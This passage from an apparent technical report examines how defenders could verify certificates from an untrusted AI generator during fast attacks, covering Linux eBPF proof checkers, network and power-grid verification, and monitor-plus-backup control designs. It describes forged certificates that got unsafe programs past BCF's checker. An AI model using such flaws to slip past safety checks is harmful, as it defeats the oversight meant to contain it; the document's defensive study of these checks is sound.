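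But making such a proof typically takes the generator at least 1,000 times as long as running the computation. If the ordinary check takes ten minutes, the succinct proof would take about a week on the same hardware. The generator could divide the work among many machines, but in most emergencies the defender would do better to run the ordinary check.

Succinct proofs are more attractive when thousands of small devices each have to verify a response. Even then, a central server could run the ordinary check once and send each device a signed verdict. This takes much less computation, but the devices have to trust the server.

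FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic and several partners, gives an idea of current costs. It proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports the following figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

| | |
|---|---|
| Proof size for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
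| Time to check on 24 threads | About 17 seconds |
| Time to check on one thread | About 21 seconds |
| One-off preparation for the model | About 39 minutes |
| Extra cost of running the model with a proof, per GPU | About 72 times, or 94 under the heaviest load |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The check takes little computation compared with running such a large model, but 17 seconds is still a long time in a fast attack. The extra threads save only four seconds, so more processors would probably not help much.

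A FlashProve proof would show that the approved model wrote a patch and that nobody replaced the model's answer in transit. Unlike a safety certificate, it would not show that the patch is safe, so it would still be valid if the model wrote a patch that overflows a buffer. For a succinct proof to establish safety, the computation inside it has to include the check against the policy.

Cryptographic proofs also complicate the trusted base. FlashProve comes with a formal proof of its protocol and a slow reference verifier written in Lean. But Help Net Security notes that its developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean verifier and the running code all match.

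### Fitting everything into a deadline

Suppose a defender has one hour before an attack reaches a critical system. Drafting takes 2 minutes, finding a proof takes 10, and deployment takes 6. The checker rejects the first two attempts and accepts the third. The total time is then:

3 × (2 minutes + 10 minutes + time to check) + 6 minutes

Everything except checking takes 42 minutes, which leaves 18 minutes for three checks. How large a proof this allows depends on the checker. In the Mathlib test, the official Lean kernel processed about 3 megabytes per second, and the fastest checker about 94. If those rates also applied to proofs about software, the results would be as follows, with missed deadlines in bold:

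| Proof size | One check, official kernel | Total time | One check, fastest checker | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 3 seconds | 42 minutes | Under 1 second | 42 minutes |
| 100 MB | 33 seconds | 44 minutes | 1 second | 42 minutes |
| 1 GB | 5.6 minutes | 59 minutes | 11 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 2 GB | 11 minutes | **75 minutes** | 21 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 10 GB | 56 minutes | **209 minutes** | 1.8 minutes | 47 minutes |

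With the official kernel, the defender misses the deadline once the proof exceeds about 1.1 gigabytes. Above 1.8 gigabytes, checking the proof takes longer than finding it. With the fastest checker, that happens only above about 56 gigabytes.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. If the second attempt succeeds, the official kernel can handle a proof of up to 2.7 gigabytes. If the defender needs four attempts, the limit drops to 270 megabytes. Five attempts would take 66 minutes even if checking were instantaneous. The table somewhat overstates checking time because it assumes that each rejected certificate takes as long to check as a valid one. In practice, a checker can stop at the first bad step, and the generator can usually detect when it has failed to find a proof.

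The table also assumes that finding a proof takes ten minutes, whatever its size. That is unrealistic for proofs that a language model writes line by line. The agents on the Fermat project averaged about 49,000 lines an hour, or 8,200 in ten minutes. At the average speed of the full build, 96 cores would process that many lines in about 13 seconds. Writing such proofs takes much longer than checking them, so a faster checker would barely reduce the total time.

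Checking is more likely to be the bottleneck when an automatic solver writes the proof. Solvers produce steps very quickly, and in Philipp's measurements checking took longer than verifying for three of the four groups of programs. A bottleneck is also more likely if the checker runs on a weak processor, such as one in a network router or an industrial controller. A defender can find out beforehand whether checking will be too slow by timing the checker on the actual hardware with the largest certificates it is likely to receive.

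## Certified filters in the Linux kernel

Linux has the nearest thing to a working version of the scheme. Its eBPF mechanism lets developers load small programs into a running kernel. Some of these programs filter out attack traffic, and a defender might need one within minutes. The kernel checks every program before running it, and researchers have extended this check to also use proofs from outside the kernel, an approach Necula and Lee used for packet filters in 1996.

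### How the kernel checks a program

The part of Linux that examines eBPF programs is the verifier. It accepts a program only if it can establish that the program uses memory safely and finishes on every input. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, explain that it follows each path through the program and records two facts about the number in each register, a storage slot in the processor:

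- the range in which the number lies, such as 0 to 255
- for each bit of the number, whether it is 0, 1 or unknown

Suppose a filter reads one byte from a packet and uses it as a position in a 100-byte table. The byte can range from 0 to 255, so the verifier would reject the program. If the filter first exits whenever the byte is above 99, the range on the remaining path shrinks to 0 to 99, and the verifier accepts the program.

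The verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe, including some with harmless loops. It works through a simple loop one pass at a time, according to LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, and refuses to process more than a million instructions, as Alden (2025) explains in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*. A loop that would finish can therefore exceed the limit.

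### Two related numbers that defeat range tracking

Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. In simplified form, it writes two records into an 800-byte buffer:

```c
a = get_stack(buf, 800);           /* writes at most 800 bytes, returns the number */
if (a < 0) return 0;               /* a negative number signals an error */
b = get_stack(buf + a, 800 - a);   /* may use only the space that is left */
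```

If the first call writes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and writes at most 500. Whatever *a* is, the second record ends at byte 800 at the latest.

The verifier gives both *a* and 800 − *a* the range 0 to 800. Both ranges are correct, but to find where the second record could end, the verifier adds the two upper limits and gets 1,600. It cannot record that the two numbers always add up to 800, so it rejects the program.

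When the eBPF verifier rejects a program, its error message may not help much with the repair. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied 235 rejections in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* and point out that the message identifies where verification stopped, not where the program lost the fact it needed to pass. An AI drafting a filter during an attack would face the same difficulty.

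### Why a cleverer verifier is not an easy answer

Prevail, a separate verifier for eBPF, tracks relations between registers. But the Linux verifier is part of the trusted base, so a mistake in any analysis that developers add to it could let an unsafe program into the kernel.

Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025) found 13 bugs in the existing code. The severe ones could give an attacker extra privileges or leak information, while others only frustrated developers. In *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, Sun and Su write that soundness bugs keep appearing because the verifier is complex and frequently updated.

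Researchers have applied formal methods to part of the verifier. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues spent four years proving the correctness of its value tracking. They found that some operations are unsound on their own and that a later, shared step corrects the results. A developer who changed that step without knowing this could expose the errors. Linux developers now run Agni, a tool that checks the range analysis, as part of their routine tests. But in 2024 nobody had formally examined the whole verifier, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024).

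Using the processor's memory protection as a second barrier around eBPF programs would limit the damage from such faults. A developer proposed this in February 2026, but Alden (2026), in *No hardware memory isolation for BPF programs*, thought the proposal was unlikely to get into Linux in its current form.

### How BCF uses a proof

BCF, the eBPF Certificate Framework, keeps the existing verifier and uses a proof only where the verifier gets stuck. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed adding it to Linux. For the program with two records, it would work like this:

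1. **The verifier gets stuck.** At the second call, its ranges allow a write up to byte 1,600.
2. **The kernel reconstructs the calculation.** It goes back through the program to find the instructions that affected the two numbers, then records exactly what they compute. The second record starts at *a* and has a maximum length of 800 − *a*.
3. **The kernel writes a condition.** It combines what is true on this path with the claim that the write goes too far: 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 800 and *a* + (800 − *a*) > 800.
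4. **A solver outside the kernel proves that no value of *a* satisfies the condition.** BCF uses an existing solver, cvc5.
5. **The kernel checks the proof and continues.** The verifier resumes from where it stopped, now with the fact it lacked.

The outside program cannot substitute an easier claim, because the kernel wrote the condition itself.

The core of the proof is that *a* + (800 − *a*) equals 800, so the condition requires 800 > 800, which is false. The full certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only show that converting between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers leaves *a* unchanged.

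BCF can also prove that a path is impossible. In Sun's example, a program computes a number that can only be 0 or −134, and a later branch runs only if the number is −136. In binary, −134 and −136 differ in a single bit. The verifier tracks each bit separately, so it treats −136 as possible, follows the branch and finds an error that could never occur. Although a person can see at once why the branch is impossible, the proof has 715 steps and is 17,244 bytes long.

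### What the tests found

Sun reports these results:

| | |
|---|---|
| Programs the verifier had rejected | 512 |
| Accepted with BCF | 403 (79%) |
| Size of the proofs | 168 bytes to 8.4 MB |
| Time to check the largest proofs | Under about 3 seconds |
| Lines added by the first of four sets of patches | 2,143 |
| Size of the complete proof checker | About 5,000 lines |

The programs come from real projects, including the networking tools Calico and Cilium. To find safe programs that the verifier rejects, Sun compiled the same source code with different compiler settings. This produced 1,588 files, which Sun reduced to 512 by removing those that the verifier processed in the same way. The 79% therefore describes programs chosen because the verifier rejected them, and does not indicate how often BCF would help with a new filter. Cai and colleagues later found a similar share across all 1,588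 files, of which 1,226 (77%) were accepted.

The largest proofs were already at the size limit, which one of Sun's patches sets at "8M" (about 8.4 MB if that means 8 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes). But most proofs are tiny. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, 98.6% took only 12 to 13 microseconds to check, so checking would add almost nothing to the time a defender needs to load a filter.

BCF keeps the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines, out of the trusted base, but it doesn't shrink that base. The kernel still relies on the verifier for everything the verifier can establish alone, and it now also relies on the proof checker and the code that writes the conditions. In the first set of patches, nearly 1,400 of the changed lines are in the verifier.

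### Forged proofs

Sun tested the proof checker for memory errors and found none. But when Cai and colleagues tried to prove the checker correct, they found 13 bugs, including three null-pointer reads and a write past the end of an array. The checker also accepted any equation from certain proof steps without checking it. These steps made up 7.2% of all steps in the proofs from BCF's evaluation.

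Some of its rules of arithmetic were wrong too. One rule replaces the comparison *y* × *a* < *x* × *a* with a statement that needs no multiplication:

*y* ≠ *x*, and *a* ≠ 0, and *y* < *x* exactly when *a* > 0

This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but the rule applies to signed numbers of a fixed size. A signed 8-bit number, for example, can only lie between −128 and 127. If *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the product 64 × 2 should be 128 but wraps round to −128. The original comparison is then true, because −128 < 0. The replacement is false, because 2 is positive but 64 is not below 0.

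The rule therefore equates a true statement with a false one, which makes any conclusion provable. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepts as proof that any chosen condition is impossible. They also loaded forged certificates into a running kernel, which accepted them. An attacker could use such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved three properties of it in Lean:

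- It accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the condition.
- It makes no memory errors and releases all the memory it reserves.
- Its running time and memory use are at most proportional to the size of its input.

For the third property, Keel sets a budget of time and memory before it reads the certificate. It deducts the time and memory used by each operation that depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if the budget runs out. This prevents an attacker from stalling the kernel with a short certificate that takes a very long time to check.

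Keel gives the same verdicts as BCF's checker on 1,588 files, but it rejects the forged certificates. It is also 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel. At about 6,600 lines of C, it is no smaller than the checker it replaces, but the proofs reduce how much of it people have to trust. The parts they must still trust include the compiler, the formal description of the arithmetic, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the part of the Linux verifier that writes the conditions.

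The two proofs that connect the C code to its specification run to more than 65,000 lines. Cai and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs with help from Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and relied on Lean to check the results.

### Designs that certify the whole program

Several other projects require a certificate for the whole program, so the kernel no longer needs its own complicated analysis. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026, compares BCF with Exoverifier and VEP and adds a new design. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) presents VeRefine, which expresses facts about values as types.

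| | What the certificate covers | Who supplies the missing facts | What the kernel has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCF | The point where the verifier gets stuck | A solver | The verifier and about 5,000 lines of checker |
| Exoverifier | The whole program | A tool outside the kernel | A proof checker and a formal description of eBPF |
| VEP | The whole program | The programmer, in annotations | A lightweight checker for compiled code |
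| VeRefine | The whole program | Automatic type inference | A checker for the inferred types |
| Fink's prototype | The whole program, for a subset of eBPF | A tool outside the kernel | A checker with a fixed set of rules and the safety policy |

Exoverifier is closest to the original idea of proof-carrying code, with general proofs about a formal description of eBPF in Lean. But according to Cai and colleagues, the proofs became very large and the developers abandoned it. VEP needs people to annotate the source code, which takes time in an emergency unless an AI can do it. VeRefine needs no annotations, and it outperformed Prevail on most of the industrial programs in its tests.

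Fink's design tries to keep proofs small by allowing only a few kinds of reasoning about eBPF. For a loop that reads a packet, the certificate would contain an invariant relating the loop counter, the current position and the end of the packet. As in the buffer routine, the checker would only have to confirm this invariant, so the kernel would not have to go through the loop pass by pass. Early experiments suggest that checking works particularly well on larger programs, where the present verifier has many paths to explore.

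The policy may be the hardest part, because it has to cover every instruction and every kernel function that a program may call, and it has to change whenever they do. Fink asks the Linux developers whether anyone could maintain such a policy. BCF largely avoids this problem because the existing verifier determines what each operation requires.

### How Linux developers have responded

BCF is still a proposal. Sun posted the patches on 6 November 2025 as a request for comments. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains the eBPF code in Linux, replied on 14 November with questions about the evidence, but said this was "not a review yet". Starovoitov had looked through many of the rejected programs and found that lots failed for similar reasons, and asked which gaps in the verifier remained beyond the three in Sun's paper. If there were only a few, developers could perhaps fix each one in the verifier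 and do without a proof checker.

Sun replied with more examples, and traced several of them to relations between registers that the verifier does not track:

- **A test on a copy.** A program copies the lower half of a number into another register and tests that the copy is at most 499. It then uses the last nine bits of the original as a position in a 501-byte table. The verifier doesn't apply the test to the original, so it allows positions up to 511.
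- **A gap in a range.** A program takes one path if a byte is 6 and another if it is not. On the second path, it later tests for 6 again. The verifier can record "0 to 255" but not "0 to 255 except 6", so it follows a branch that can never run.

Sun noted that the verifier could handle the second case by splitting the range in two, but it would then have more states to explore.

Another of Sun's examples appears to contain a mistake. A program subtracts 4 from a byte and leaves the path if the result is below 2. Sun concluded that the byte must be at least 6 on the remaining path, so it cannot be 0. But the program compares the result as an unsigned number, so 0 − 4 wraps round to 4,294,967,292, which is not below 2. The path may be impossible for some other reason, but a sound checker would have rejected this argument. Sun had analysed the case by hand and invited corrections.

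Cai and colleagues had to add Sun's patches to Linux 6.19 before they could test Keel on it. Work on the verifier itself continues. The bpfconf (2026) programme for the developers' meeting in May 2026 included a talk on better handling of loops, and *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) deals with impossible paths inside the verifier. Reviewers also have little time to spare. LWN's *BPF in the agentic era*, which describes how AI coding agents are changing work on eBPF, reports a "deluge of patches" awaiting review. It would be a lot to ask these reviewers to take on a 5,000-line checker in which researchers have since found 13 bugs.

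### A harmless filter can still drop the wrong packets

Suppose that each message to the vulnerable buffer routine arrives in one packet, and that the first two bytes of the packet contain *n*. A defender could block the attack with this filter:

```c
if (data + 2 > data_end) return PASS;   /* too short to contain n */
n = data[0] * 256 + data[1];
if (n > 128) return DROP;
return PASS;
```

The verifier would reject the filter without the first line, because the filter might read past the end of the packet. The third line does not affect the verifier's decision. If the generator had written `n < 128` by mistake, the filter would pass every oversized message and drop every legitimate one except those of exactly 128 bytes. The verifier would still accept it, because both versions read the same two bytes. BCF would not catch the mistake either, because the kernel requires a proof only when it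 cannot establish safety itself.

The defender could require a further proof before loading the filter:

For every packet that contains *n*, the filter returns DROP exactly when *n* > 128

The proof is easy for this filter because *n* has only 65,536 possible values, and a computer could even try them all. However, neither Linux nor BCF requires such a proof, so the defender would need a separate tool that derives the claim from the policy and checks it. The defender must still decide whether *n* > 128 is the right way to recognise the attack. Sen and Chakraborty make a similar point about ordinary use of eBPF, where the verifier's check is necessary but can't establish that a program follows an organisation's own rules.

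Even "harmless to the kernel" is a narrow guarantee. The Linux permission to load eBPF programs is broad, and Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues warn in *KRAKENGUARD* that a compromised process with this permission can spy on sensitive activity or disrupt the system. A defender who gave the permission directly to the generator would therefore trust it with far more than packet filters. It would be safer to give the permission only to a small loading program that attaches accepted filters at one fixed point in the network code.

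The verifier can also reject a good filter when it is needed. Small changes in the code, including ones the compiler makes, can cause it to reject a filter it previously accepted. A defender with prepared filter templates should therefore compile and load each one in advance, with the same compiler and kernel version as on the live machines, and repeat the test after every update.

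## Networks, power grids and disease: certificates that depend on a model

A proof about a Linux filter relies on a description of the instructions the kernel executes. People designed those instructions, so the description can be nearly exact. Other emergency responses act on things that are harder to describe. Rerouting traffic affects hundreds of devices, cutting load affects generators across a grid, and a new drug affects human bodies. A certificate for any of these proves something about a model, and the result holds in the real world only if the model is accurate enough.

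### Computing where packets can go

Networks are the easiest of the three to model. A router or switch forwards packets according to a table of rules. Each rule matches a range of destination addresses and specifies either the next device or that the packet should be dropped. If two rules match, the one with the higher priority applies. Anyone who has all the tables can work out where a packet will go.

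The older version of the Internet Protocol alone has more than four billion addresses, so a checker can't follow each one separately. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) groups packets that every device treats alike into equivalence classes. The program sits between a network's central controller and its devices, and checks each new rule before it takes effect.

Suppose a switch has one rule for addresses that start with 11.1 and another for those that start with 12.1. The controller adds a rule for all addresses that start with 11. This can't affect the 12.1 addresses, so VeriFlow ignores them. The new rule and the 11.1 rule divide the addresses that start with 11 into three classes: those that start with 11.0, those that start with 11.1, and those that start with 11.2 or higher.

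For each class of packets, VeriFlow draws an arrow from every device to the device it forwards them to, then follows the arrows. Packets will circulate in a loop if the arrows lead back to an earlier device, and will be lost if the arrows stop before the destination. The same method shows whether traffic can bypass a firewall.

VeriFlow computes the answer itself, so the generator doesn't have to send a proof. A certificate could still make the checker simpler. Suppose a defender wants to stop an infected server from reaching a database. For each class, the generator could list a set of devices that includes the server's switch but not the database's, with no arrow leading out of the set. The checker would only have to confirm those facts, going through the arrows one at a time. The set plays the same role as a loop invariant, because the server's packets start inside it and every step keeps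 them there.

### How long a check takes

Khurshid and colleagues tested VeriFlow on a simulated network of 172 routers with 5 million routing entries. Checking a rule change took 0.38 milliseconds on average, and 97.8% of changes took less than one millisecond. The slowest took 159 milliseconds because it affected 511 classes, whereas 94.5% of changes affected only one.

*Delta-net* (Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad, 2017) reduced the average to about 0.04 milliseconds. It divides the addresses wherever a rule's range begins or ends. For instance, if one rule drops addresses 10 and 11 and a lower-priority rule forwards addresses 0 to 15, the pieces are 0–9, 10–11 and 12–15. A single graph records which pieces travel along each arrow. Delta-net inspects only the rules on the device where a rule changes, while VeriFlow searches the rules of the whole network.

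Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *APKeep*, give less than a millisecond per rule change as an example of real-time checking. *VERCEL* (2024) compares several tools on data from Stanford University's campus network. The averages for the last four tools follow from the ratios it reports:

| Tool | Average time per change | Changes checked within 0.25 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 0.053 ms | 99.7% |
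| APKeep | 0.09 ms | 96.4% |
| VeriFlow | 0.42 ms | 96.1% |
| AP Verifier | 1.9 ms | 13.3% |
| NetPlumber | 8.7 ms | 23.6% |

Delta-net was even faster on these data, but it models only forwarding by destination address, and emergency filters often also match the sender or the type of traffic. Checking reachability is NP-hard once arbitrary filters are allowed, so no known method is fast in every case.

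An emergency response may also change far more at once than a routine update. When Khurshid and colleagues removed one link at a time from their simulated network, most removals affected more than 1,000 classes. Checking took 1.15 seconds on average and 4.05 seconds at most. For very large changes, they suggest installing the rules immediately and checking them in parallel. A defender who doesn't trust the generator should instead wait the few seconds for the check to finish before installing the rules.

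These tools start from finished tables, but in many networks the routers calculate their own tables by exchanging messages. Checking a change to their settings therefore requires a model of that exchange too. *CB-VER* (2026) took 0.4 seconds to verify each of two properties of a small school network. On a network of 2,000 nodes, it took less than 20 seconds to find that the verified properties would hold after up to 19 link failures. The school network could lose one link and keep its connections, but the second property, about route length, could fail if any link was lost. Such results matter during an attack, when links are more likely to fail.

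### Comparing the network before and after a change

A defender also wants to know that a change leaves other traffic alone. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Network Verification*, describe a change to a large cloud provider's backbone that took engineers four attempts over three weeks. They wanted traffic from region A to region D to stop passing through region B:

1. The first version had no effect because routers in region B still advertised the old route as preferable.
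2. The second moved the right traffic, but a typing error also moved other traffic.
3. The third fixed the typing error, but the traffic now took a detour through region B because of an old mistake in the link settings. The second version had the same fault, which the engineers had missed among the other changes.
4. The fourth worked.

The engineers inspected the differences by hand. An experienced engineer can examine only tens of traffic classes a day, but a change can affect more than 10,000.

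Xu and colleagues' tool, Rela, compares the two versions of the network automatically. For this change, the specification requires traffic on the old path to move to the new path and all other traffic to stay where it was. The specification is about ten lines long, although the change moved more than 100,000 flows. It applies the clause on preserving service to a whole network.

On a global backbone with more than 1,000 routers, Rela checked 80% of complex changes within 20 minutes. That is far quicker than inspection by hand, but it may be too slow to counter a fast attack. Rela can't represent devices that rewrite packets. *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT* (Xu, Kincaid and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can handle many of these devices, but its prototype is considerably slower.

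Network changes give defenders many chances to practise. *RoutingBench* (2026) reports that one global cloud network changed its packet filters an average of 3.6 times a day and its routing settings 3.9 times a day during one week of February 2025.

### Network models are incomplete too

Models of computer networks leave things out, even though people designed every part of the networks. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, tried the open-source tool Batfish on 1,500 configurations from a large operator's live network. Batfish could not process any of them, because its model did not support some of the features they used.

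That kind of failure is safe, since it produces no certificate. A tool that accepts a configuration but predicts the wrong behaviour is more dangerous. In one incident that Krentsel and colleagues describe, a router sent an unusual but valid message that crashed the routing software on another manufacturer's devices and caused a partial outage. A model in which routers follow the protocol and never crash could not have predicted this.

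They also surveyed 30 network engineers, of whom only 30% had tried to use verification. *Aether* (2026) reports that most open-source verification tools are little used in live networks. But according to Xu, Kincaid and colleagues, most if not all of the largest cloud companies use such tools.

Krentsel and colleagues propose replacing part of the model with the manufacturers' own router software. The software runs on ordinary computers, where the emulated routers exchange messages until their tables settle. A verification tool then checks the tables. Starting the emulation can take tens of minutes, but later changes settle much faster, so a defender should keep a copy running. The emulation still replaces the physical hardware with software, and each run shows only one order of events.

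### Barrier certificates

Physical systems change continuously, so a proof about them can't go through a program's steps one at a time. In control theory, a barrier certificate does the job of a loop invariant. It is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state *x* of the system and meets three conditions:

1. *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
2. *B*(*x*) > 0 in every forbidden state.
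3. *B* never increases as the system moves, whatever disturbances the model allows.

*B* therefore starts at or below zero and never crosses it, so the system can't reach a forbidden state. If the system moves according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *d*), where *d* is the disturbance, the third condition is:

∇*B*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *d*) ≤ 0 for every permitted *x* and *d*

The left-hand side is the rate at which *B* changes. This condition covers every course of events that the model allows, whereas a simulation follows only one. The generator has to find *B*, but the checker only has to confirm that it meets the three conditions.

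### A load cut on a 50-hertz grid

Suppose attackers disconnect a power station. Demand now exceeds supply, and the remaining generators slow down as they give up some of their stored energy. In the simplest model, the grid's frequency falls from 50 Hz at this rate:

50 · Δ*P* / (2*H*) hertz per second

Δ*P* is the power deficit as a share of the system's capacity. *H*, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the full capacity.

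The policy requires the frequency to stay at or above 49 Hz. The generator proposes to disconnect 0.12 of the load within one second, and the model assumes that Δ*P* is at most 0.12 and *H* is at least 4 seconds. The frequency then falls by at most 50 × 0.12 / 8 = 0.75 Hz per second. With *t* for the seconds since the attack and *f* now standing for the frequency, a suitable barrier certificate is:

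*B* = 50 − 0.75 · min(*t*, 1) − *f*

The checker confirms the conditions as follows:

- **Start:** At *t* = 0 the frequency is 50 Hz, so *B* = 0.
- **Forbidden states:** If *f* is below 49, *B* is greater than 50 − 0.75 − 49 = 0.25.
- **Motion:** During the first second, the middle term lowers *B* by 0.75 per second, and the falling frequency raises it by at most 0.75. After the cut, supply covers demand, so the frequency stops falling and *B* can't increase.

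Since *B* never rises above zero, the frequency never drops below 49.25 Hz.

If *H* is really 2 seconds, the frequency falls twice as fast. It passes 49 Hz after two-thirds of a second and reaches 48.5 Hz by the time of the cut. The proof was valid but assumed the wrong value of *H*. This mistake is plausible because *H* depends on which generators are running. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and add little inertia unless their controls imitate it.

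| Actual *H* | Fall per second | Frequency after one second | Latest cut that keeps 49 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.75 Hz | 49.25 Hz | 1.33 s |
| 3 s | 1.00 Hz | 49.00 Hz | 1.00 s |
| 2 s | 1.50 Hz | 48.50 Hz | 0.67 s |

The model also leaves out generators that automatically raise their output, which is a conservative simplification. It treats the whole grid as having one frequency, which may not be conservative.

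The policy also needs an upper limit on the cut. If the deficit is only 0.04, a cut of 0.12 leaves a surplus of 0.08, and the frequency rises by 0.5 Hz per second until generators reduce their output. A policy with only a lower limit would allow disconnecting every customer, just as a memory policy allows the reject-all patch.

Real grids need much larger models. Ten generators, each described by a rotor angle and a speed, have 20 variables. If a checker divides each variable's range into ten intervals and tests every combination, it must cover 10²⁰ cases. Ammann accepts in *Safeguarded AI* that it may be impractical to find an exact formula proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Ammann's alternative is a neural certificate, in which a second neural network learns the function *B*. The checker must still confirm the conditions for every state, not just those used in training,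 so checking a learned certificate can also take a lot of computation.

Ammann also describes systems that combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, which reduces what the defender has to prove about the AI. In the example, the backup could be the fixed load cut, which takes one second. If the assumptions about Δ*P* and *H* hold, the monitor can let an unproved controller try something less disruptive until the frequency falls to 49.75 Hz. The backup then still has time to keep it at 49 Hz.

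### What a certificate can cover in medicine

Suppose an infusion pump may give a patient at most 10 milligrams of a drug in any 60 minutes. Before each dose, the pump's program adds the new dose to those of the last hour and refuses it if the total exceeds 10 milligrams. A certificate can prove that the program never orders more than the limit. The patient then stays within the limit, assuming that the pump delivers what the program orders and that nobody gives the drug by another route. The proof doesn't show that 10 milligrams is a safe limit, which is a medical question.

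Machines that make DNA to order could also enforce a rule, for example that no stretch of 50 letters in an order matches any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. A computer can test this directly, but a different sequence that does the same harm would pass.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and envisage AI systems for biochemical design that refuse to produce anything not "provably safe for humans". That would require a model from which we could derive a substance's effects on the body, including in people who have rare genes, have other illnesses or take other medicines. No such model exists, so doctors learn from trials how well drugs work and what side effects they have.

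A trial gives statistical evidence. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, the chance that none of 3,000 participants has it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A trial of that size with no cases is therefore good evidence that the side effect is rarer than one in 1,000, if the participants resemble future patients and the researchers watch them for long enough. A certificate could confirm that the researchers' software assigned treatments at random or followed the planned analysis, but the trial would still need participants.

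Responses to an epidemic have the same difficulty. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, and a proposed restriction reduces transmission by 65%. Each person then infects 0.875 others, and 1,000 new cases per round of infection fall to about 260 after ten rounds. If each person actually infects 3.5 others without the restriction, they still infect 1.225 with it, and the 1,000 cases grow to about 7,600. Early in an outbreak, it may be unclear which figure is right.

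Ammann suggests that verification in epidemiology and similar sciences may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. For instance, a checker could confirm that the groups in an epidemic model always add up to the whole population. This would catch some mistakes, but a consistent model can still make wrong predictions.

### The dispute over world models

Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems and define limits on what may happen in them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a framework with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that establishes whether an AI system meets the specification according to the model. On this view, proofs about a model can justify high-stakes decisions.

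Andrew Dickson and other critics reply that both the models and the data about the starting state are too poor for such proofs to guarantee much. These are separate problems. The wrong value of *H* is a fault in the model. In a network, the model may be right while the controller's map shows a broken link as working. Better measurement doesn't always solve the problem with the data, because in some systems small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, it is about 1,000 times as large after ten days, and halving the initial error extends a reliable forecast by only one day.

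One answer is to use conservative bounds. A grid operator who is unsure about *H* could assume it is at least 2 seconds instead of 4. The certificate would then hold in more situations, but the cut would have to take effect within two-thirds of a second. The operator also has to choose a bound on Δ*P*. An attacker can deliberately exceed a bound based on past accidents, for example by disconnecting two power stations when the operator has allowed only for the loss of the largest. In medicine, a bound wide enough to cover every possible side effect would rule out every drug.

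Another answer is to check the model while the system is running, and Ammann's programme includes such monitoring. In the grid example, the frequency falls by at most 0.15 Hz in the first 0.2 seconds under the model's assumptions. If *H* is really 2, it falls by 0.3 Hz, which shows that an assumption is false. A faster backup that completes the cut 0.4 seconds after this check would still stop the fall at 49.1 Hz.

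Such a check can miss errors that cancel each other out. With a deficit of 0.24 and an *H* of 8 seconds, the frequency falls at the expected 0.75 Hz per second. But a cut of 0.12 covers only half the deficit, so the frequency keeps falling. The monitor therefore has to keep running after the response.

Input data need checking too. *CrossCheck* (2026) describes a system that validates the data a cloud company's traffic controller uses. It ran alongside the live network for four weeks without a false alarm. False alarms matter because operators may switch off a check that often blocks good responses. Run-time checks are much less useful when the harm is irreversible or appears late, as with a side effect that takes years to develop.

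The most convincing answer is to keep to narrow domains. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. A proof that an attacker can't take over a component doesn't need a model of how the helicopter flies.

The critics' objection is therefore strongest for medicine, where nobody can write down an adequate model, and weakest for networks, where operators can read the rules from the devices. Power grids fall between the two because engineers know the equations well, but a certificate is only as reliable as the current values it uses for quantities such as *H*.

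### Where ARIA's programme stands

Britain's largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, has moved away from physical systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, is spending £59 million on the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to develop methods for providing such guarantees.

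In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to train specialised AI systems for the work. According to ARIA (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Ammann, now the director, reports that £18 million went instead to tools that help AI agents write and check formal models and proofs.

ARIA later made cybersecurity the main application and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for security products that a separate team will attack with AI tools, according to Innovate UK Business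 Connect's *ARIA*.

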